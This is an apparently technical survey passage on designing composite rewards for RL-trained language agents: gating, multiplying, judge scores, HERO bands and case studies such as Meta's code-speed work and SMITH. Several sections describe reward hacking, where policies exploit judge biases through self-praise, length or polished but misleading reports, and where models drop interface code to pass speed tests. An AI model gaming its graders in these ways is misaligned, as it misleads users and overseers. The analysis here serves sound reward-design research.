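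On a concave stretch of the front, the best policy is the hasty one when the weight is below 0.5 and the thorough one when it is above 0.5. No weight makes an intermediate policy the best. This could contribute to results like the length sweep, where several weights gave the same behaviour before one gave a different result, although the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the difference in difficulty. The smoother trade-off in *Decomposer* suggests a front that bends outwards, at least in the range tested.

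Lu and colleagues respond to the limit by changing the weights during training, but how much the limit matters depends on what the developer needs. An agent that tossed a coin before each task to decide whether to act thoroughly or hastily would average 60% on both measures, which beats the balanced policy. If only the averages matter, the developer therefore loses little by missing the dent. But a user whose task fails quickly gains nothing from another user's slow success. If individual runs need to be both successful and short, the sum of the two averages is the wrong target, because it is the same whether or not the successful runs are also the short ones.

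## Should the signals be added, or paid only when the task succeeds?

A developer who wants successful runs to be quick or high-quality has to build that condition into each run's score. One way is gating, which counts the extra signals only if the task check passes. Another is to multiply success by a factor for quality or efficiency.

### The four runs under each form

With the weights used so far, the forms are:

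Added: R = T + 0.5Q − 0.3S + 0.2U

Gated: R = T × (1 + 0.5Q − 0.3S + 0.2U)

Multiplied by quality: R = T × Q

Multiplied by efficiency: R = T × (1 − S)

The table gives each run's score, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Run | Added | Gated | Success × quality | Success × efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow success | 0.90 (+0.42) | 0.90 (+0.62) | 0.40 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| B: quick success | 1.30 (+1.18) | 1.30 (+1.32) | 0.60 (+1.35) | 1 (+1.73) |
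| C: polished failure | 0.65 (−0.05) | 0 (−0.97) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: long failure | −0.15 (−1.56) | 0 (−0.97) | 0 (−0.96) | 0 (−0.58) |

The gate leaves the rewards for the two successful runs unchanged and sets those for both failures to zero. Run C now has a clearly negative advantage, which stays negative whatever the quality weight. Under the plain sum, doubling that weight to 1.0 gave C the same reward as A. With the gate, the same change raises A to 1.10 and B to 1.60 but leaves C at 0.

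Gating also corrects the ranking error that per-component normalisation caused. When the developer normalised each component separately, C scored higher than A (+0.41 against +0.26). If the developer first sets every component to zero on failed runs, the same procedure gives A +0.77, B +1.85, and C and D −1.31 each.

The last column of the table shows the danger of multiplying the signals. Run A finished the task but used 30 steps, so its efficiency factor is zero and it scores the same as a failure. The gated sum avoids this because even the worst possible success (no quality, maximum step penalty, a thumbs-down) still earns 0.5. A product can also guarantee a minimum reward for success. With the factor 1 − 0.3S, run A would earn 0.7 and run B would earn 1. The difference in reward between a bare success and a failure therefore matters more than whether the signals are added or multiplied.

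When a product has several graded factors, the trade-offs between them also vary. Under T × Q × (1 − 0.3S), raising quality by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward in a quick successful run (S = 0) but 0.07 in a slow one (S = 1). This suits a developer who cares most about runs that are good in every respect, but it makes the weights harder to interpret.

Gating has two drawbacks. First, it magnifies errors in the task check. If a faulty test rejects run B's correct work, B loses 1 point under the plain sum but all 1.30 under the gate. Faulty tests like those found in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro make this a real concern for coding agents. Second, when every run in a group fails, all the scores are zero and the group provides no training signal. The gated reward still separates quick runs from slow ones in groups where every run succeeds, because it is then identical to the plain sum.

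### Rewarding short answers only when they are correct

Liu and colleagues tested a gate on the mathematics task from the previous section, in which DeepSeek-R1-7B earned separate rewards for correctness and length. Under their general rule, a model receives the easier reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold. In this task, a short answer earned the length reward only if it was correct.

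The gate changes the score of short wrong answers only. With equal weights, a short wrong answer scores 1 without the gate, the same as a long correct one, and 0 with it. A short correct answer scores 2 and a long correct one scores 1 in both cases. The table shows the results on the AIME competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
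| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With both methods, the gate recovered accuracy, but more answers ran long. Only gated GDPO ended up more accurate than the model before training. More answers ran long because nearly half the attempts on problems this hard are wrong, and a wrong attempt no longer earns any reward for being short. On MATH, an easier benchmark where the model is right about 94% of the time, only 1.4% of answers exceeded the length limit with gated GDPO.

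The accuracy gain is less general than the AIME figures suggest. Averaged over the five benchmarks in the experiment, the gate left accuracy unchanged at 68.3% under GRPO and raised it from 68.9% to 70.3% under GDPO. The gate did reliably reduce the early loss of correctness during training to a slight dip.

Part of the gain may come from a heavier penalty for being wrong. Under the gate, a short wrong answer scores 2 points less than a short correct one, instead of 1. A developer could get a similar gap by doubling the weight on correctness, but that would also give long correct answers an extra point, which would weaken the relative pressure for brevity.

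### Meta's study of code speed

In the most thorough comparison of reward shapes, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained models to write programs that are both correct and fast. They assembled 2,723 programming-competition problems and wrote additional tests, some with inputs large enough to reveal which programs are slow. On 1,302 of the problems, human solutions differed enough in speed to make timing informative. The team trained on 1,000 of these and tested on the other 302. The model read a problem and wrote a single program, which it could not run or revise.

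Each program produced up to three signals:

- A correctness gate passed if the program got every correctness test right. It could run out of time on the speed tests but could not give a wrong result on them.
- A speed gate also gave a pass or a fail. In one version, the program had half a second per test and could exceed this on at most 10% of tests. In another, the team ranked its running time on each test against human solutions, and its average position had to be in the fastest 30%.
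- A graded score measured speed on a continuous scale, from the share of tests that timed out or from the ranking.

The researchers combined these signals in several ways. An additive reward averaged correctness and speed. A "two-gate" reward checked correctness first and gave credit for speed only to correct programs. A "collapsed" reward treated the two as a single condition, so a program had to be both correct and fast to earn anything. A multitask version kept the signals apart by scoring some attempts only on correctness and others only on speed. In their pass-or-fail versions, the three combined rewards assign these scores:

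| Program | Additive | Two-gate | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but slow | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong but fast | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong and slow | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The additive and two-gate rewards differ only in how they score wrong but fast programs. Liu and colleagues made the same kind of change for short wrong answers. The two-gate and collapsed rewards differ only in how they score correct but slow programs, so comparing the three rewards comes close to testing one decision at a time.

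The next table gives results after 10,000 training steps, using the version that ranks programs against human solutions. "Fast half" means the share of all programs that were correct and ranked in the fastest half of human solutions. The smaller model is Qwen 2.5 7B and the larger is Meta's CWM 32B. The first row shows a model trained for correctness alone on the same enlarged set of tests.

| Reward | 7B: correct | 7B: fast half | 32B: correct | 32B: fast half |
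|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% | 71.5% | 35.6% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% | not run | not run |
| Multitask | 30.3% | 21.8% | not run | not run |
| Additive | 35.8% | 25.4% | 68.3% | 49.9% |
| Two-gate | 47.6% | 29.8% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| Collapsed | 46.2% | 31.3% | 70.2% | 50.4% |

On the smaller model, giving partial credit to wrong but fast programs lowered correctness by about 12 percentage points compared with the two-gate reward, and it also produced fewer fast correct programs. The collapsed reward was best on speed. Its lead over the two-gate reward is only 1.5 points in this table, and repeated training runs of the 7B model suggest that differences of up to about 2 points could be chance. But the collapsed reward also led on the larger model, and with the half-second limit its lead on the 7B model was 3.1 points.

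On CWM the additive reward did far less harm. It lowered correctness by about 2 points and matched the collapsed reward on speed. A plausible reason is that CWM solves about 70% of the problems, so a fast wrong program is less often among the best in its group. The additive reward also weighted speed and correctness equally, and a smaller speed weight might have harmed the 7B model less. These results are strong evidence against adding a large, easily earned component when the model is weak, but only slight evidence against adding signals in general.

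A pass-or-fail speed signal also worked better than a graded one. Under the two-gate reward, the 7B model's share in the fast half was 29.8% with a pass-or-fail gate, 27.5% with ten speed grades and 24.3% with a continuous score, while correctness stayed between 47.1% and 47.6%. Chambon and colleagues attribute this to noisy timing, because a coarse signal hides small fluctuations that a continuous score passes on to the model. Even on the dedicated machines they used, rerunning a program moved its average rank by about 3 percentile points. On the ordinary training machines, the rank of unchanged code differed by 41 points on average between its best and worst reruns.

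They also tried giving correctness a larger share of the reward. With the continuous score, a correct program earned between 0 and 1 depending on its speed, and a wrong one earned −1. Raising the minimum for a correct program to a third and then to a half lowered the share in the fast half from 24.3% to 21.9% and 21.4%, close to the result of training on correctness alone. Correctness also fell slightly, from 47.6% to 47.1% and 46.4%. Once the gate is in place, a bigger margin between success and failure seems to help little.

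The collapsed reward may also lead partly because it favors speed more strongly. Among correct programs, being fast is worth 2 points under the collapsed reward and 1 under the two-gate reward. The absolute gap matters because the team subtracted the group mean from each reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, since division would magnify isolated timing errors.

### Where a gate still fails to protect success

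Before designing their gates, Chambon and colleagues tried a naive reward based on average running time in seconds. Correctness fell from 46.9% to 43.1% compared with training on the same tests, and the fast half grew only from 20.6% to 21.7%. In the main text they describe this reward as going only to correct programs, which would make the result evidence that gating can fail. But the formula in their appendix adds the speed score to every program's reward, so a wrong program that finishes almost instantly scores nearly 0, the same as a correct program that averages ten seconds. If they ran the formula as printed, the drop in correctness is another harm from adding the signals, not evidence about gates.

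Firmer evidence comes from experiments with speed gates that were too strict. One set of experiments gave each test its own time limit, based on the running times of human solutions to that test. A program then had to match fast solutions on every kind of input, although different people may have written the fastest solution for each. After 5,000 steps, correctness was 31.0% to 35.5% with these limits, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% for two other speed rewards. Most rewards in this comparison were of the collapsed type, which gives wrong programs no credit for speed.

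The likely cause is the score for correct but slow programs. Suppose two programs in a group of four are correct but slow and the other two are wrong. A two-gate reward gives 0 to the correct pair and −1 to the wrong pair. A collapsed reward gives all four −1, so the model learns nothing about correctness from the group. Such identical scores become more common as the speed gate gets stricter, and the team stopped the experiments early because too many groups had them. Run A has the same problem under the efficiency product, where a slow success scores the same as a failure.

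Qwen 2.5 32B shows a milder version of this. Training on the enlarged tests for correctness alone brought it to 60.0% correct. The collapsed reward lowered this to 55.7% with the human ranking and to 48.2% with the half-second limit. A two-gate reward with ten speed grades kept correctness at 59.6%, but 36.3% of programs were in the fast half, compared with 39.6% for the collapsed reward. The abstract reports that the best configurations preserve correctness, but this holds better for the other two models than for this one. A developer who can't accept fewer correct programs has good reason to prefer the two-gate reward, even though the collapsed reward produced more fast programs.

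A gate also protects only the features that the check covers. The speed-trained models tended to remove class wrappers and other interface code, because it took time to run and the training tests accepted programs without it. Those interfaces would then have been missing when another system called them. To protect such features, a developer has to add them to the check or reward them separately.

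Gating one component doesn't guarantee a good mixture either. *Afterburner* (2025) trained a model to improve existing programs repeatedly, using their measured running time and memory. Its reward was a weighted sum of format, correctness and efficiency, and only programs with correct output could earn the efficiency part. *Afterburner* reports that GRPO raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 47% to 62%, and the chance of beating human submissions on efficiency from 31% to 45%. But according to Chambon and colleagues, the share of solutions slower than every human reference grew from 0.33% to 7.33%.

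The average can improve while the tail gets worse, possibly because the model began to solve harder problems and solved some of them with slow methods. A slow correct program still earns the format and correctness rewards, so the sum reinforces it over a wrong one. Whether this is a fault depends on the designer's purpose, but a designer who needs every solution to meet a speed limit would have to require it explicitly, as the collapsed reward does.

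### The argument over partial credit

The main argument for rewarding failed runs is that on hard tasks there may be little else to learn from. If an agent succeeds 5% of the time and makes eight attempts per group, all eight fail in 66% of groups. Under a gated reward, those attempts all score the same, so about two thirds of the computation spent on that task produces no update. Adding conditions to the gate makes such groups more common. Chambon and colleagues required programs to be both correct and fast, and found that 40% to 50% of groups had identical scores at the start of one 7B run.

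A failed run can also contain good decisions. *Verifiable Memory*, a system that trains agents to manage what they store and recall during long tasks, gives credit to individual actions for this reason. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) use one judge to score each memory operation, such as saving a fact or restoring an earlier observation, and combine its verdict with a score for the whole run:

advantage of an operation = local advantage + run's advantage − cost of rule violations

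The local advantage compares each operation with others of the same type, such as a deletion with other deletions. A useful retrieval can still contribute positively in a failed run, and a careless deletion need not receive full credit because the run succeeded. The training signal for each operation is the sum of the run's advantage and the local advantage. If a failed run has an advantage of −0.8 and a retrieval has a local advantage of +1.2, the sum is +0.4, so training makes that retrieval more likely while discouraging most of the rest of the run.

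The argument against partial credit is that the extra signals are useful on a failed run only if scoring higher on them brings the agent closer to success. Run C scores well because its report is polished and its user was misled, and neither moves the task forward. If C and D were the only two runs in the group, the plain sum would give C an advantage of +1 and D −1, so training would teach the agent to write misleading reports. Shrinking the weights on the extra signals doesn't help, as Wang's results with household agents showed.

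Partial credit is easier to defend when a program checks something that success requires. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on programming problems with rewards for the share of tests passed and for short, fully correct solutions. They then added a third reward for code that ran without errors, whether or not it passed the tests. Averaged over the four benchmarks, this reward cut the share of programs with errors by about 7 percentage points under both GRPO and GDPO. It didn't reliably increase the share of tests passed, which rose by 1.0 point under GRPO and fell by 1.4 under GDPO.

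Developers can also make a gated reward more useful by sampling more attempts per task. At a 5% success rate, the chance that every attempt in a group fails drops from 66% with 8 attempts to 44% with 16 and 4% with 64. Chambon and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem partly for this reason. Sampling more takes a lot of compute, particularly for agents whose runs last many steps, and it doesn't help on tasks that the agent never solves.

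### Using extra signals only when every run fails

A compromise is to ignore the less reliable signal as long as the task check can tell runs apart. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, do this for mathematics, with a process reward model, a model that grades each step of a solution. Their rule depends on the results in the group:

- If some answers are correct and others wrong, training uses ordinary GRPO on correctness and ignores the step grades.
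- If all are wrong, training uses the step grades.
- If all are correct, there is no update.

All-wrong groups were common. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got every attempt wrong on 45.6% of problems in the MATH training set and 82.9% of problems in a harder set. One pass of ordinary GRPO training lowered these figures only to 39.9% and 78.2%.

When every answer in a group is wrong, *VeriGate* scores each step rather than the whole answer. It adds the step's grade to the grades of all later steps, then subtracts the average of these sums across the group and divides by their standard deviation. A step therefore gets more credit when sound reasoning follows it. But if the grades are never negative, the sum also tends to grow with the number of steps remaining, which could favour long solutions and counteract a composite reward's penalty on excess steps.

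The improvement over GRPO is modest, and the experiments cover only mathematics. Average accuracy over the six test sets rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one. More than two thirds of the smaller model's gain came from a single test set, and a variant of GRPO without step grades reached 26.6%. The headline gains of about 20% and 12% are larger because they are averages of relative improvements.

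The gate made a much larger difference. When Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model on one combined step grade per answer and ignored correctness, average accuracy was 10.0%. When they used the same grade only in all-wrong groups, accuracy was 26.7%, nearly as high as with the full method. However, the 10.0% result comes from replacing the correctness check, which is more drastic than adding to it. They also added the correctness reward to the step grades on every problem, at several weights. Raising the correctness reward's weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

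A separate experiment gives better evidence that failed attempts can be useful. The researchers trained the smaller model only on the 2,969 MATH problems that it had failed on every attempt after a first round of training. Ordinary GRPO then averaged 14.9% on the test sets, against 24.7% for *VeriGate* and 23.4% for the combined step grade. Some of that gap may come from ordinary GRPO making the model worse, rather than from the step grades improving it, because ordinary GRPO had scored much higher when trained on the full set of problems. The models trained with step grades still solved fewer than 2% of the hard problems, so what they learned showed up mainly on easier ones.

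That experiment also showed how the combined grade can mislead. Solutions from the model trained on it averaged 0.51 under the process reward model used in training, but only 0.03 under a different one. *VeriGate*'s solutions scored 0.20 and 0.14. The model trained on the combined grade had learned habits that raised its score with one grader, such as writing long, neatly structured answers. Subtracting the group average offers some protection, since a trick that raises every grade in the group equally brings no benefit, but a trick used in only some of the runs still gives those runs an advantage.

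The fallback relies on the step grader for the hardest problems, where Agrawal and colleagues found its grades least reliable, with many correct solutions graded low. It can also treat the same failed run in opposite ways, depending on the other runs in the group. Run C would have a negative advantage in a group with one success, but a positive one in a group of failures if the grader scored its report highly. On a task the agent almost never solves, nearly every group contains only failures.

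*VeriGate* would need changing before it could work with a full composite reward. On the four example runs, it would give A and B the same advantage, because it counts only correctness when a group contains both successes and failures. A developer could instead use the gated sum whenever at least one run succeeds, which keeps B ahead of A, and use another signal only when all runs fail. A program's record of sub-goals reached would be a safer signal than a thumbs-up or a grade for the final report, since an agent can get those without making progress on the task.

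## How can a judge's quality score be added without outvoting the task check?

A gate stops a judge from rewarding failed runs, but it also removes the judge's score from groups where every run fails, where a second signal could help most. Many teams therefore let the judge score every run and limit its influence in some other way. How tight the limit should be depends on how the judge scores runs and what mistakes it makes.

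### How a judge arrives at a score

Many judges give a true-or-false verdict on each criterion of a weighted rubric. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a frozen copy of the model from before training as this kind of judge, so the judge's standards can't drift as the policy changes. A different, stronger model grades the final tests.

Other judges grade on a scale. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a world model, a language model that predicts what a terminal, website or other environment will return after an agent acts. A judge gives each prediction 1 to 5 points for each of format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, for a total of 5 to 25. If the judge fails to return a valid score, the prediction gets 0, so a judge malfunction penalizes the policy more than the worst possible prediction would.

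A judge can also compare the work with a reference answer. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a language model explores a software environment and then writes practice tasks based on what it did, so each task comes with a recorded solution. The judge checks whether the agent's run contains the essential steps of that solution or equivalent ones. With a plain judge, the agent barely improved in training. Detailed scoring rules helped, and adding the reference solution brought the agent's performance close to that of an agent trained on human-curated data.

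A judge can pick the better of two attempts instead of scoring each one. The Qwen team tried this by showing a judge the environment's real output and two predictions of it, one from the current model and one from the model before reinforcement learning, and asking which was closer. Training converged slowly because the judge returned only a win or a loss, and its choice became unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently. The team also tried asking a judge whether a prediction could have come from a real environment. That version barely converged, mainly because the judge rejected too many good predictions.

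Some teams train a reward model, which learns to score answers from examples of better and worse ones. Its scores need not have a fixed range.

### Typical errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases it names include preferences for long answers, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. Noise tends to average out over many runs, but a policy can learn to exploit a bias.

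Self-praise can raise a judge's score substantially. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers that claimed to be correct had a mean rubric score of 0.83. When a language model regraded them with instructions to watch for this shortcut and find supporting text for each criterion, the mean fell to 0.42 under the same rubric weights. The stricter grader may have rejected some sound answers, so the gap may not all be inflation. If it were, the extra 0.41 would add about as much reward as a thumbs-up at the quality weight of 0.5 used in the four-run example.

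In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) measured how often a reward model accepts wrong answers, using 750 answers to 250 maths problems whose solutions are hard for a program to check. With a low threshold, the reward model accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. A higher threshold cut these figures to 62.4% and 18.1%. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while the strictest accepted only 10.1% of the correct ones. There is good reason to combine the two methods, because the reward model mostly erred by accepting wrong answers and the checkers by rejecting correct ones.

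Reliability also varies from task to task, so a judge with good average accuracy can still add mostly noise on some tasks. For each group that contained both right and wrong answers, Tao and colleagues calculated how often the reward model scored a right answer above a wrong one. The median was 92%, but in 13.7% of the groups the figure was between 40% and 60%, which is close to chance.

Several good runs may also tie on quality. A rubric with five equally weighted criteria, for example, allows only six different scores. The quality score then can't separate the tied runs, but *OPD Before RL* points out that length penalties or other terms still can.

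### Rising scores and falling accuracy

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect a policy that is exploiting its judge. Every 20 training steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers to new questions. If a judge is always too generous by the same amount, its score curve is higher but has the same shape. So if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, a fixed bias in either judge can't be the cause.

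Tao and colleagues used an independent program as their reference, which is better than using a second judge. They trained models on maths problems using only the reward model's scores, and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems with checkable answers. When the training problems were hard to check, the mean reward rose from below 5 to over 30 in the first 100 steps and passed 40 by step 150. Accuracy fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and was effectively zero by step 150.

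A mixture of easy-to-check and hard-to-check problems only delayed the collapse. Accuracy reached about 80% at step 100 and fell to near zero by step 150, while the reward kept rising. On two sets of easy-to-check problems, the reward rose more slowly and accuracy held at roughly 75% to 80%. The reward model was trained on easy-to-check problems, so its scores were probably less reliable on hard-to-check ones.

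In the paper's main results, this same kind of training on hard-to-check problems reaches 79.6% on MATH500, so the researchers presumably stopped training earlier or used an earlier checkpoint. Stopping early can evidently hide the problem. The experiment used a learned reward model on maths, and a prompted judge grading an agent might fail more slowly or in other ways. Still, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool rubric graders.

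### The SMITH training failure

A judge may also cause trouble when program checks supply most of the reward. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a failure during the development of SMITH, a system that trains a model to write and use small software tools. Each tool has a Python function and a schema that gives other models the function's name and inputs. If the schema names a function that isn't in the code, the tool is useless.

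The reward for writing a tool was:

R = format + test score + 0.5 × judge's score

The format score gave half a point for matching function names and another half for matching inputs. The test score was the share of test questions that a second model, the evaluator, answered correctly with the tool. The judge, a larger Qwen3 model, scored the code from −0.5 to 1. Training went well for five steps, and then the trend reversed.

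| Step | Environment reward | Test score | Structural failures | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.363 | 0.386 | 34.9% | 0.460 |
| 3 | 2.026 | 0.557 | 2.1% | 0.670 |
| 4 | 2.043 | 0.684 | 9.4% | 0.710 |
| 5 | 2.123 | 0.662 | 2.6% | 0.722 |
| 6 | 1.641 | 0.500 | 23.9% | 0.561 |
| 7 | 1.402 | 0.332 | 28.6% | 0.453 |

(The logged reward at step 5 is slightly higher than the formula allows. The other columns imply at most about 2.02, so the log probably counted something differently.)

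The test score fell mainly because more tools failed the structural check and automatically scored zero. The team had also replaced the evaluator with a newer copy of the policy just after step 5, which could have lowered the score, but tools that passed the check still answered 5.26 of 8 test questions at step 6, compared with 5.44 at step 5. By step 7, the working tools had become worse as well. Dividing that step's test score by the share of tools that passed gives about 3.7 questions out of 8.

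Tam and colleagues blame a habit they call naming drift. In steps 3 to 5, tools that split their work into several helper functions had done well on the tests, and the judge's instructions also favoured such code. The model wrote more and more helper functions, until the name in the schema often matched none of the main functions in the code. Of the 46 failures the team found in the step 6 logs, 26 were due to missing functions and 20 to mismatched inputs.

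They also blame mismatched penalties. When the named function was missing, the structural check gave zero, but the judge only halved its score. If the judge gave such a tool 0.4, the tool would earn 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 in total, despite scoring zero on the structural check.

However, 0.2 would rarely be enough to reinforce a broken tool. The tool's reward would have to exceed its group's mean, so the judge's score would have to be more than twice that mean. With average rewards between 1.4 and 2.1, the score would have to exceed 2.8, but the judge's maximum is 1. Partial credit could make a broken tool's advantage positive only in a group where nearly every tool failed. In other groups, it would only make the penalty slightly smaller.

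The account is also in tension with the paper's statement that the system ended failed attempts before the judge saw them, which would mean they earned nothing from the judge. The logs fit that statement. Dividing the judge's average score by the share of tools that passed gives 0.74 at both step 5 and step 6, as expected if failed tools counted as zero and the judge's average score for the rest hadn't changed. The arithmetic therefore shows an incentive that such a reward could create, but it doesn't establish what caused this collapse.

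The judge could still have contributed by rewarding helper functions in working tools. But the tests rewarded the same style, so separating the two effects would require a rerun that changed only the judge. Structural failures had also jumped at step 4 and then fallen, so some of the later rise may have been ordinary instability early in training.

The fixes make sense even if the diagnosis is incomplete. The judge's score is now zero when the named function is missing, and the judge is instructed to look for that function first. The team also recommends ignoring the judge whenever the structural check gives zero, or using it only to break ties between tools that pass. However, the corrected code still gives half credit for mismatched inputs, which breaks the paper's rule that a fatal error should earn nothing from any component.

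They also advise logging each type of structural failure separately. An alarm at 10% would have gone off at step 6, the same step at which the overall reward fell. It wouldn't have given an earlier warning, but it would have pointed to the cause.

The judge's instructions are also meant to counter its tendency to favor polished work. In one example, the task includes a fifth-degree equation. A tidy program that solves only quadratic equations should get 4 out of 5 for clarity but 1 overall, while an ugly program that can solve the fifth-degree equation should get 1 for clarity and 2 overall. If the overall grade is divided by five and given a weight of 0.5, the working program earns only 0.1 more from the judge than the tidy one, so the tests have to provide most of the difference in reward.

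Dropping the judge altogether would have reduced accuracy on some tasks. In the finished system, which handles the judge's score as a separate component, accuracy on unfamiliar reasoning tasks was 78.3% with the judge and 67.8% without it. On questions about large tables, it was 40.4% with the judge and 18.3% without. The judge made no difference on questions about images.

### Confining the judge to a band

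Tao and colleagues proposed HERO, a method that prevents a reward model from ranking a failure above a success. It sorts the runs in a group by whether they passed the check. Within each set, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If m is a run's rescaled score, its reward is:

failed run: −α + 2α × m

successful run: (1 − β) + 2β × m

With α and β both at 0.1, failures score between −0.1 and 0.1 and successes between 0.9 and 1.1. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, the bands can't overlap. Applied to the judge's scores for the four example runs, the method gives:

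| Run | Judge's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow success | 0.4 | 0.90 | +0.78 |
| B: quick success | 0.6 | 1.10 | +1.18 |
| C: polished failure | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.78 |
| D: long failure | 0.3 | −0.10 | −1.18 |

The polished failure stays far below the slow success, however highly the judge rates it. But the rescaling always fills the whole band, so judge scores of 0.60 and 0.62 for the two successes would produce the same rewards as scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The bands also give little protection when every run fails. If a group contained only C and D, they would still get advantages of +1 and −1, as with the plain sum. The bands don't correct the checker's errors either, so a correct answer that it rejects can get at most 0.1.

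The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 maths problems with easily checked answers. The table shows average accuracy on four tests with checkable answers and accuracy on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are harder to check.

| Reward | Checkable tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Checker only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Best plain weighted sum | 58.7% | 61.4% |
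| Bands | 60.8% | 69.4% |
| Bands and extra weight on uncertain problems | 62.0% | 73.2% |

The best plain sum gave the checker and the reward model equal weight, and was hardly better than the checker alone. With bands, accuracy on HardVerify-Math was eight points higher. With only 250 problems, each score has a standard error of about three points, so this gain is more convincing than the further 3.8 points from the last row. The plain sum may have done poorly partly because of scale. If it used the reward model's raw scores, then even with weights of 0.9 for the checker and 0.1 for the reward model, a lead of more than nine points on the reward model would outweigh a correct answer.

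The last row multiplies all the rewards in a group by a factor that grows with the spread of the reward model's scores. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel this factor, so the adjustment can help only if training skips that division.

Grading failures helped more than grading successes. Using a band only for wrong answers raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the checkable tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the harder set. This is evidence against always gating the judge's score, since a gate would discard the scores on failed answers, which helped most. Some of these "wrong" answers may have been correct but missed by the checker, and the reward model could still rank them above real mistakes.

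Narrow bands of 0.05 worked best with easily checked problems, and wider bands of 0.1 or 0.2 worked best with a mixture. A reward model ten times larger brought no clear benefit. The gains were also smaller for a second model, OctoThinker-8B. Trained on the same kind of problems, it averaged 40.1% on the checkable tests with HERO and 37.6% with the checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, however, it scored only 28.4% with HERO, compared with 31.6% with the checker alone.

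### Giving the judge a small weight

A simpler way to protect the task check is to give the judge a small weight on a limited scale. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for Reagent, an agent that searches the web, reads files and runs code. They trained a reward model to read a whole run, write a critique and give a score from 0 to 1, without access to the correct answer. The reward was:

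R = correctness + 0.3 × reward model's score

If correctness counts as 0 or 1, a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 1. As with the bands, correct answers always rank above wrong ones when a group contains both, but when all the answers are wrong, the reward model's score alone determines their ranking.

Adding the score improved most results. Accuracy rose from 34.0% to 36.9% on GAIA, a test for general assistants; from 32% to 41% on the search benchmark xbench; and from 61.6% to 72.8% on Bamboogle, which needs facts from several sources. Fan and colleagues describe the gains as consistent across all benchmarks, but their tables show exceptions. Accuracy fell from 36.5% to 30.8% on GAIA's middle difficulty level and from 94.5% to 94.1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

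They also varied the weight on xbench and the 2024 AIME maths exam. Results improved as the weight rose from zero, levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4, and dropped slightly at 0.5. The AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points, and this experiment isn't precise enough to show which weight in that range is best.

In another version, the agent made a second attempt after reading the critique of its first, and training compared both sets of attempts in one group. GAIA accuracy rose further, to 43.7%, even though the finished agent received no critiques during the test. A judge's explanation can evidently contain useful information that a single number leaves out.

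A weight that is safe in one system can be too large in another. Zhai and colleagues use a judge in two ways. First, it scores the whole run. Correct work gets a score in a high range and incorrect work gets one in a low range, and the exact value depends on efficiency and errors along the way. These ranges resemble HERO's bands, but here the judge also classifies the work as correct or incorrect, so a failure it misclassifies as a success gets a score in the high range.

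Second, a language model labels every step as good or bad. The system normalises these labels and the run's overall score separately, then combines them:

advantage of a step = α × (sum of the labels from that step onwards) + overall score

The evaluation benchmarks check results with programs, so they provide an independent measure. The table shows average success rates for Qwen2.5 models with α = 0.1.

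| Training signal | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 33.6% | 54.6% | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| Step labels only | 20.2% | 42.5% | 51.3% | 63.4% |
| Both | 38.4% | 59.2% | 56.8% | 64.9% |

The combination was best in every case. Step labels alone did much worse than the overall score on AppWorld, where the agent operates everyday apps, but slightly better on BFCL, a test of calling software functions over several turns.

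Raising α to 0.3 made the 14B model learn faster at first. It reached 45% on AppWorld after 20 steps, compared with 28% for training on the overall score alone. By the end it had fallen to 43%, while training on the overall score alone reached 55% and α settings of 0.1 and 0.2 reached about 59%. Choosing α from the first 20 steps alone would therefore have meant choosing the worst of these settings. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have overfitted to the judge's labels.

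The formula helps explain why a weight of 0.3 was too high for AgentEvolver but not for Reagent. Reagent adds one score per run, whereas AgentEvolver adds a label for every remaining step. If ten steps remain and each is labelled one standard deviation above average, the labels contribute 3 at a weight of 0.3, while an overall score one standard deviation above average contributes 1. Even at a weight of 0.1, the labels would contribute as much as the overall score.

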